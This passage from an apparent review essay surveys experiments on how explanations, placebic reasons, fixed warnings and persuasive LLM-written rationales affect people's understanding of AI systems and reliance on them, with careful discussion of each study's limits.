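Suppose the loan officer sees a chart in which "months at current address" counted against an applicant. The chart shows only how the length of his stay affected this one answer. The AI may treat a longer stay, or another applicant, differently. But the officer may conclude that he would have done better if he had lived there longer, or that short stays count against everyone. She can read the chart correctly and still form false beliefs about the AI.

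Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people form false beliefs from accurate explanations. They asked 200 people in the UK, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, to read explanations from a system that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. The system's model was either an equation or a decision tree. Both were simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were accurate and that any false belief came from how participants read them.

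Every participant saw four types of explanation, each with a short description of its purpose. For each type, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two as true or false. The percentages in the table are for the statements that could be judged true or false.

| Explanation | What it conveys | What people wrongly took from it | Correct on what it conveys |
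|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance chart | How much each input matters to the model overall | Whether an input raises or lowers a person's risk | 68% |
| Decision surface, a two-way map of predictions | How one person's result changes as two inputs vary | That these two inputs matter most | 85% |
| Counterfactual statement | A small change that would give this person a different result | That the inputs it mentions matter most | 53% |
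| The model itself | The full equation or tree | That the input at the top of the tree matters most | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations neither confirmed nor ruled out. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", and significantly worse with the other three types of explanation. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. On average, people chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the correct answer four times.

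Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely people are to read too much into it. Their evidence is mixed. Counterfactuals were harder to understand than the chart or the decision surface, and people over-read them less. But the model itself was the hardest to understand, and in the main statistical analysis, people did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of the chart or the decision surface. The safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't stop people from over-reading it.

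Background knowledge may also have contributed. One of the statements that the importance chart neither supported nor ruled out was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. A person could mark this "true" from general knowledge without misreading the chart, though that would still be a false belief about what the chart shows.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

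People tend to think they understand something far better than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." Xuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Chromik and colleagues that found this illusion in users of feature-importance explanations. These users overestimated how much they had learned about the system from explanations of single answers.

The confidence ratings in the 200-person study show a similar problem. On statements that the explanations settled, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On statements that the explanations left open, however, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell, both for the feature-importance chart and for the model itself. The differences for the other two explanation types were not significant.

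Part of this could come from the wording of the answers, because people who felt unsure may have chosen "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know". Then the correct answers would come with low confidence even if nobody had understood the explanation's limits. The researchers found that less confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often overall. That weakens the objection but doesn't show what people meant by the answer on a particular question.

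The same gap appears in studies that don't depend on this wording. The students in the kitchen study became more confident but did not predict any better. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident in their predictions about GPT-4, though the predictions hardly improved. Users' sense that they understand an AI is therefore a poor reason to stop checking its answers.

### Whether conversation can correct the misreading

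Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied how people come to read too much into an explanation, and then tried to correct this. They first interviewed nine people without machine learning training about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees looked at a feature-importance chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how one applicant's score would change as each input varied.

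The nine participants mostly read correctly what the explanations showed. When a question went beyond that, they rarely replied that the explanation didn't contain the answer, and instead inferred one from an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine used the slope or shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most to the applicant's current score, and assumed that the curves would apply to other applicants. Seven assumed that the changes listed in the counterfactual were the most important inputs. The interview questions probably encouraged this, since they asked for the top three inputs even when the explanation didn't show them.

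Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help, although together they contained the answer to every question. People tended to settle on one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One interviewee misread the curves, then saw that the importance chart seemed consistent with this reading and took that as proof it was correct. Others ignored an explanation that didn't fit what they thought.

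A chatbot that answered each question by showing a suitable explanation often failed too. Its answers gave people the right information but not the reason their earlier conclusion was unfounded, so they could accept the new explanation and still misread the old one.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that corrects the misreading before it answers. When someone looking at the curves asks which input is most important, the chatbot explains why the curves can't show this, then shows an importance chart. The researchers tested this with 316 people, half of whom saw importance charts and half curves. Some people had only the explanation, some had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and some had the full version, which also supplied a second explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot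 tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Group | Importance chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large gains, and people had to remember what they had learned, because they no longer had the chatbot. But someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60% on the ten questions. Among people who saw curves, those with only the explanation scored 40.1% overall and those with the full chatbot scored 72.0%, so only the full version did better than that. The chatbot groups may have learned that "cannot tell" is often the right answer, because they had just spent several minutes asking questions, most of which went beyond what the explanation could show. But people with the full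 chatbot also improved on the questions that the explanation did answer, so they weren't simply answering "cannot tell" every time.

The experiment had no group that used the ordinary chatbot, which the researchers had tried only with the nine interviewees. People with the new chatbots spent about 16 minutes on the study, while the others spent 10, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time with the explanations. The researchers tested people soon after the conversation and did not check whether they remembered what they had learned. The test covered only what people understood about the explanation, so it does not show whether they would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

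Participants without a chatbot also saw a short, fixed note describing what their explanation conveys, but they still missed most of the explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues did not test a fixed note about what the explanation leaves out, such as "This chart does not show whether a higher value would help." They argue that listing every limit in advance would burden readers, who would have to work out which ones matter to them. But a single line about the most common misreading would take far less work than a chatbot, and it could go under every chart.

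## Experiments with empty explanations and standard warnings

An explanation can influence people through its content or just by being there. Researchers separate these effects by comparing people who get no explanation, an empty (placebic) one, or a real one. Standard warnings raise a similar question, because people may stop paying attention to a notice that appears under every answer.

### The photocopier experiment

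The comparison comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which tested whether people listen to the reasons others give them. An experimenter waited in a university library until someone was about to use the copying machine, then asked to go first with 5 or 20 pages. Some of the 120 people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had fewer.

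| Favour | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, empty reason | Agreed, real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content. When a request comes with a reason, they agree out of habit. If the favour is larger, they pay attention to the reason, and an empty one works no better than none. For large favours, the advantage of a real reason fell just short of statistical significance.

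The result for small favours is less solid than it looks from the percentages, because the 33-point gain from an empty reason is a difference of five people. The man who ran about half of the sessions also knew the hypothesis, so he could have unintentionally asked more persuasively in some conditions.

Two later studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, included the original requests but did not reproduce the original result. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) describes both, along with a third study in which people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. The paper concludes that people do think about what others say to them. The third study supports this only weakly, since a person could notice a selfish reason and still miss an empty one. The failed replications are stronger evidence,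 although their samples were small too. The 93% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what people will do with an AI.

### Empty reasons from an AI

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison with a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third group read that the algorithm used these details to work out her calorie needs, and saw how certain it was of each recommendation. In fact, the researchers had written all the recommendations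 in advance.

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. On six of the eight questions about trust and understanding, the median rating was the same for empty and real explanations. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

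Each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues did not run significance tests, so the numbers can't be generalized beyond these participants. The empty explanation of the meals also contained some information. It told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The second half gives no information, but the first half is a claim about how well the salad would work. The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have acted on that claim. Choosing the salad also wasn't a mistake, because it suited the mother's goal, though not her taste. The study therefore can't show whether empty explanations make people accept wrong answers.

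In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert divided 37 adolescents among three versions of Wiski, a website for practising mathematics. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more, and students could take one or choose their own from a list. One version gave an empty explanation, which stated only that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Another gave a real explanation, which estimated how many attempts the student would need and showed how many similar students had needed.

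Students who received real explanations had significantly higher trust scores, which combined several questions, than students who received an empty explanation or none. The empty explanation made no significant difference compared with none. Some students noticed that it was empty, and one complained that "Wiski just says calculated by the algorithm". Another wrote that because the algorithm recommended the exercise, "I trust the algorithm". Two students in the group without explanations seemed to believe that they had received some.

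Students who saw no explanations accepted fewer recommendations than those who saw real or empty ones. Empty explanations may therefore have changed what students did without changing how much they said they trusted the site. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between empty explanations and none was significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.039). Students also had little at stake, and some had instructions from their teacher to practise a particular topic, so they may have clicked on whatever came first.

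### Satisfied but no better at chess

Unlike the nutrition and mathematics studies, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* tested whether people could use what they had read. It had 108 online workers solve chess puzzles. In up to ten practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended a move after each mistake. One group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another got an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried five test puzzles without help. Solving a puzzle in fewer moves and less time earned a higher score.

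| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups, and people rated the empty explanations no worse at explaining than the actionable ones. Yet people who had seen actionable explanations scored significantly higher on the test than those who had seen empty ones. During practice, the group with empty explanations had done best, significantly better than the group with none. The researchers suspect the empty explanations gave people confidence in the assistant, and then in themselves, without teaching them anything they could use without it.

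However, actionable explanations did not significantly beat having no explanation. One possible reason is that blurring the rest of the screen whenever an explanation appeared annoyed people and slowed them down. The test result also depends on heavy filtering. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This probably removed many people who weren't trying, but it could also have removed some who tried but had learned nothing.

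### Plausible reasons with no basis

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call "bogus explanations", which are specific and sound plausible but have no connection with how the AI reached its answer. These are harder to detect than empty explanations, which an attentive reader can recognise as empty.

Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, heard 20 seconds of each, and judged whether each song had come first or last in the contest. They then saw the verdicts of a simulated AI that was right half the time, and could change their own. For half the participants, each verdict came with a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

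If any reason-like text persuaded people, this group should have followed the AI more. But only 7 of its 40 members switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw no explanations. This is weak evidence that bogus reasons made people less likely to follow the AI. The three-person difference isn't significant, and the average switch rate was 8% in both groups. The group with explanations also happened to get more of its first answers right before seeing any explanations (70%, compared with 63% in the other group), so its members had less reason to switch. Both groups had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made any explanation less persuasive.

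Few participants saw anything wrong with the explanations. Some of the paragraphs praised the singer's delivery, although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody pointed this out, and two of the 23 people who commented on the explanations called them implausible. The group with explanations gave slightly higher ratings on the trust questionnaire, but only 31 people filled it in. As in the mathematics study, what people said about the AI did not match what they did with its answers, but this time the mismatch was in the opposite direction.

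### The case for an empty control group

Most studies compare people who see an explanation only with people who see none, so they can't tell which of the two influences was at work. Eiband and colleagues therefore proposed adding a group that gets an empty explanation. The total effect then splits into two parts:

real − none = (empty − none) + (real − empty)

Each word stands for that group's average result. The first bracket is the effect of having any explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. In the photocopier experiment, a real reason raised agreement to small favours by 34 percentage points, 33 from the presence of a reason and 1 from its content. For large favours, the real reason added 18 points, all from its content. Without the empty-reason group, the experiment would have shown both gains but not their different causes.

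Ooge and colleagues also find empty explanations useful because the comments of people who receive them show how closely those people read and how much explanation they want. If half of the users are content with an empty explanation, a designer can conclude little from good ratings for the real one.

Empty explanations can irritate people or make them doubt the system, so they aren't a neutral control. In an earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, cited by Ooge, meaningless explanations lowered people's estimates of an image recogniser's accuracy. A real explanation may then look good only because the empty one did harm. On the chess test, actionable explanations beat empty ones by 0.027 and no explanation by 0.019, and only the first difference was significant. Without the no-explanation group, the actionable explanations would have looked more useful than they were, so researchers need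 both comparison groups.

Eiband and colleagues suggest using empty explanations as placeholders in real products, for instance while a system has too little information about a new user to give a real reason, though they also worry that companies could use them to deceive people. Ooge and colleagues advise against placeholders because students who saw the empty sentence gave the site the lowest median rating for integrity. That difference was not statistically significant, but the advice still seems sound, because an empty explanation that works makes people accept an answer without giving them any way to tell whether they should.

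### Does a standard warning change what people do?

A warning is supposed to do the opposite and make people more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a fixed warning with two more elaborate ways to encourage care. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be wrong about half the time.

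One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw the same text at the end of every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw an argument for the model's answer but not the answer, which they had to work out.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the model's. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

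| How people saw the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With the fixed warning | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38%* |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37%* |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the group with the warning improved on both measures. Neither change was significant alone, but the ratio of the two rates, which is higher when people accept right advice more readily than wrong, rose significantly from 1.17 to 1.62. Bo and colleagues conclude that a simple, fixed sentence improved appropriate reliance more than the specialised methods did.

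This result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. On the jars, people who saw the warning moved less far towards the advice, but the ratio did not improve significantly. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio with the ratio for plain advice, counting three ways of defining reliance for the jars. Only one was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily be luck. That result also rests on only two logic questions, and the warning did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

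Each participant saw the warning four times. In daily use, a person might see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues expect its effect to fade as people learn to ignore it. Participants were also told not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't verify answers in the usual way, and the warning could at most make them think again.

ChatGPT's standard notice tells users only that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with plausible but false statements from AI systems, including one in which Kıyak and colleagues tested this notice on medical students who were using ChatGPT to help with diagnosis. Students who saw the notice followed ChatGPT's advice about as much as students who didn't. The review doesn't give the size of the difference, so a small effect remains possible.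 Still, the notice apparently did little, even though the students had some medical training and were doing a task where a warning is especially important.

Blanchard and colleagues describe four steps a user must take to avoid relying on a wrong answer: suspect that it may be wrong, check it, find the error, and act on what the check revealed. A warning addresses the first step, but the user can still fail at any of the others. In another study they review, a warning about an AI's sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them just as much.

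Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they cover. They think information about where an AI tends to fail is more promising, but that the evidence is still limited. As an example, they cite the descriptions of failure patterns that Cabrera and colleagues tested.

### What people say they want from a warning

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking its output, 75% said they checked it at least some of the time. A common method was to compare the answer with search engine results or another website.

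Respondents also highlighted the words they liked or disliked in several sample notices. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it. For "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1. Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies give clear advice on how to check results and avoid repeating vague warnings. Some respondents wanted information the sample notices lacked, such as how to check quickly or how often the AI is wrong. One objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

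How much people like a notice is a poor measure of whether it works. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving" and "getting more accurate", which can't help anyone catch an error and could encourage people to check less. Such messages are also recommended by the researchers, who work at Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public service campaigns. Bo and colleagues found that all three of their methods for making people careful lowered ratings of how helpful the advice was, including the warning that may have improved how people used it.

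People's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable, because the survey recorded no behaviour and many people would rather describe themselves as careful than careless. About one in nine said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This catches absurd answers but misses plausible errors, which are the most likely to do harm.

These findings don't establish that instructions work better than vague warnings. The logic experiment included an instruction to verify, which may have helped, while the medical students saw only a statement that mistakes happen, which apparently didn't. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and the AI's errors. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers under both notices and record who checks, who finds the error and who changes their decision.

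## Decision experiments: reliance on right and wrong answers

To test whether an explanation makes reliance more appropriate, researchers show one group the AI's answer alone and another group the same answer with an explanation supporting it. If they instead compared the second group with people who had no AI, they couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right with probability p. If an explanation raises acceptance of its right answers by Δr and acceptance of its wrong answers by Δw, then

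change in accuracy = p·Δr − (1 − p)·Δw

For example, suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of its answers by 6 percentage points when it is right and 14 points when it is wrong. The gain (70% of 6) and the loss (30% of 14) are both 4.2 points, so people's accuracy doesn't change, although they accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### Early experiments with rules and charts

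In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 online workers to make 50 yes/no judgements each from short descriptions of real people. Half judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, and half judged whether someone had a high income. In each half, a third of the participants worked without AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule naming the few facts that determined it. The rules came from Anchor, one of the methods in Hase and Bansal's prediction test. The AI was right on about 84% of the income cases and 69% of the reoffending cases.

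On the income cases, people who saw predictions were significantly more accurate than people without AI, whether or not they also saw a rule. Adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of where it erred. The rules did not significantly change how often they accepted correct or incorrect predictions.

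Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could reasonably have concluded that explanations improve decisions. They had also expected explanations to help more people outperform the AI, but 10 of the 100 people who saw only predictions did so, compared with 4 of the 100 who also saw rules. These numbers are too small to prove much. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so the rules could still have helped or harmed slightly.

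The rules gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones. For instance, a participant might read in a rule that the AI predicted a new offence because the defendant was young and had several earlier offences. The participant could confirm both facts in the description, but they would be just as true of a defendant who never offended again.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early experiments in which explanations did harm. It reports that explanations in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made people accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI. In the other experiment, by Jesus and colleagues (2021), people who saw feature-importance explanations made less accurate decisions than people who had only the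 raw data.

Explanations did not improve accuracy in either Alufaisan's experiment or Bansal's. A loan officer given Alufaisan's rules would probably catch about as many of the AI's mistakes as she would with no explanation, but she would catch fewer with explanations like those Bansal and colleagues tested.

### Explanations written to persuade

Anchor's rules are terse and don't sound like arguments. A language model can write a fluent case for any answer it gives, which might make its explanations easier to understand or only more persuasive. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on the 2020 experiment, tested explanations of this kind in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had 320 people judge 20 cases each. Some judged incomes, as in the 2020 experiment, and others judged whether a secondary school student would pass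 a course.

Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which was right on roughly three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also saw explanations, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with one style per group. The style did not depend on what each person knew or doubted. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only once it was complete, which made the explanation harder to skip.

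Marusich and colleagues had registered a prediction that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy. They found that no style significantly affected people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. But people who saw neutral explanations, the kind a chatbot might produce without being told to persuade, followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. The increase was of borderline significance for the persuasive style and smaller for the extreme one, perhaps because people found its exaggerations unconvincing.

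The researchers then separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only predictions were noticeably more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. People who also saw explanations were less able to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, because their acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as their acceptance of right ones, and in some cases more. This is the study's most important result but also one of its less certain ones, because Marusich and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and their one-step workflow did not record what people would have answered without the AI.

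The explanations may have improved accuracy slightly even though the experiment found no change, but only by making people agree more often with an AI that was usually right. If acceptance rose by five percentage points for right and wrong predictions alike, and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by two points. An experiment with 80 people per style would probably be too small to detect that.

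Two other unplanned analyses were unfavorable to persuasive explanations. About 30% of people who saw predictions alone and 31% of those who saw neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, though the difference was not significant. People who saw extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to answer, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared, and their decisions were no more accurate.

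Readers seem to treat a written explanation as a sign of quality. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when its answers come with explanations. They also describe *Tell Me a Story!* (2025), in which Martens and colleagues turned feature-importance scores into prose. General users found the prose more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and they understood the model's reasoning much better. But the prose did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the AI's. This is good evidence that written explanations can teach people about a model, but better understanding may not change what they do.

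### What the pooled results show

Marusich and colleagues note that their accuracy result agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues. The meta-analysis pooled many experiments and found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions beyond what the AI's predictions achieve alone. It is more reliable than any single experiment with 50 people per group, but it covers older kinds of explanation. It also measures overall performance, which, as the formula above shows, can stay level while people get worse at rejecting the AI's errors.

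An average across tasks can also hide the tasks where explanations help. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival, in which Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved decisions, possibly because a picker can compare the explanation's description with the mushroom in front of her. Someone judging a stranger's income from a table can't make a similar comparison, because the table doesn't contain the answer.

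### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

Participants in these laboratory studies had little at stake in a stranger's income. A field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested explanations on work that an organisation needed done. MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, had 228 people screen 48 applications to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and decide whether each met the minimum standard for the next round. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it.

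Participants made some decisions without AI, some with only a "pass" or "fail" recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale was plausible text that GPT-4 generated to fit the recommendation, not a record of how the model had reached it.

The team has published several versions of its findings, which differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. The abstract of the 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI recommendations improved screening with or without rationales. Rationales made people follow the recommendations more, especially recommendations to reject, but did not improve decisions further. In the current version, as Wright (2026) quotes it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only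 recommendations without rationales improved decisions, although people followed those with rationales more.

The versions therefore differ on whether an explained recommendation is better than no AI. In each version, adding a rationale increased compliance but brought no benefit over the recommendation alone, the comparison that isolates the explanation's effect.

The results for right and wrong recommendations are clearest for rejections. Wright reports that rationales led screeners to follow wrong recommendations to reject more often, so they turned away more applications that a panel of experts would have advanced. A company blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds that the panel had four members and that screeners also let through fewer applications the panel would have rejected. If so, the rationales made screeners readier to reject more than they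 affected their judgement of quality. This is a poor trade in a first round, because later reviewers can still stop a weak application but never see a good one that the screeners rejected.

Okoone also reports agreement rates of roughly 75% for both forms of AI, compared with 54% for people working without it. If these second-hand figures are right, most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The rationale would then have had a small additional effect overall, concentrated in the rejections, where it did the most harm.

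"Wrong" also has a weaker meaning here than in the income study. It means that the recommendation disagreed with the experts, who could have misjudged a new idea. The 2025 abstract mentions evidence that rationales increased the rejection of unconventional applications with high potential, but "high potential" is a judgement, and no one yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

### Facts and matters of opinion

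An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, gives the most informative details. It separates objective criteria, which concern things a screener can measure or look up, from subjective ones, which call for an opinion, for example about how original an idea is.

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application when they had AI recommendations, with or without a rationale. They followed GPT-4's recommendations to reject on a subjective criterion 12 points more often when these came with a rationale. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion or recommended a pass. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts, so familiarity with the programme did not make people less susceptible to the rationales.

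One plausible reason is that the screener can check only one of the two kinds of rationale against the application. If GPT-4 writes that an application gives no evidence of a trial, she can look for that evidence herself, but for a claim that the idea lacks originality, she has only her own opinion to weigh against a confidently worded paragraph.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse activity. When the AI recommended rejection on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, and this link was stronger when the AI gave a rationale. The researchers take this as early evidence that people who engage more deeply with a recommendation scrutinise it more. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, because a specific factual claim may give a sceptical reader something to check first.

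But the clicks do not show that reading the rationale caused anyone to overrule the AI. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that screeners may have been looking to justify a disagreement. Someone who already liked an application would click more and overrule more, whether or not the text helped. Overruling the AI is also useful only when the AI is wrong, and these results do not separate correct overrides from mistaken ones.

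The later version makes that distinction. Wright quotes its conclusion that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which people correctly reject a wrong recommendation, because people rely on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Both findings can be true, since a rationale may help the few people who investigate it but discourage everyone else from investigating.

### Language models as the readers

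Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether well-written explanations are useful, but they used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of human readers. The experiments therefore can't show what people would do. But they include an empty-explanation control and a test with corrupted data, both of which would be easy to repeat with people.

A forecasting model predicted one household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. The same two language models wrote explanations of its forecasts, based on scores for how much each input had contributed. The language models then acted as judges in several tasks, with or without the explanations. In one experiment, the explanation described a different week, so it was fluent and specific but irrelevant. The table shows how often the judges were right.

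| Task for the judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| The same task, with an explanation of another week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five explained examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
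| Recognise that an ordinary forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The small gains in most of the other rows could be due to chance, but the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The researchers corrupted the data by giving the model implausibly low past consumption for cold weeks and implausibly high consumption for warm ones. The explanations accurately described how the forecasts followed from these figures. A judge who knew that heating uses electricity in winter might have noticed the problem, but the explanation made the forecast sound sensible. The explanation was faithful to the model but still hid the failure, because it described only how the model used the data, and the error was in the data itself. The bank's applicant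 has the same problem when the AI uses his old income.

Lukassen and colleagues also argue that explanations raised the judges' confidence just by being there. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the first experiment, confidence rose mostly because the judges received extra data, and the explanation added no significant increase. In the second, real explanations raised confidence significantly, but the effect of irrelevant ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Another limitation is that the judges were language models assessing text that they or each other had written. Hong and Roth's results are a further reason for caution, since their AI judges benefited from explanations far more than people did.

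### When checking costs less than doing the task

The most developed argument for explanations is that they can make an AI's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking the AI easier than doing the task themselves. On this view, earlier explanations failed because they didn't save people any work.

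Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by working through the passage themselves or by studying the summary and its explanation. Vasconcelos notes that both were equally hard, so unsurprisingly people just accepted the AI's decision. She expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

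The argument treats checking as a purchase. One way to write it is that a person will check an answer when

w · d · B > C

Here w is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is what she gains by avoiding the error, and C is the effort of checking.

Suppose the loan officer thinks the AI is wrong about one application in ten. A check would reveal 80% of its errors, and each error she misses adds an hour of work later. Checking therefore saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of later work per application. If she has to spend ten minutes rereading the whole file to check, she is better off accepting the AI's answer. If the explanation directs her to the one document that matters, and she can read it in two minutes, she should check.

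In this account, accepting an AI's answer without checking can be sensible when errors are rare or do little harm and checking is slow. Telling people to be more careful would then help less than making the check quicker or the stakes clearer to them. The account is also a reason to be cautious about the negative results. Alufaisan and colleagues paid participants $4 each and Marusich and colleagues paid $5, apparently regardless of how well they did. People with so little to gain from doing well might ignore an explanation that they would use at work.

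But the effort of checking can't explain everything. In the 2026 income and student experiment, people who saw explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw predictions alone. If they had merely ignored the explanations, the two groups would have followed it equally often. The screeners at MIT Solve also complied more with the AI when they had rationales. An explanation must therefore be able to affect w as well as C, by making the AI seem less likely to be wrong.

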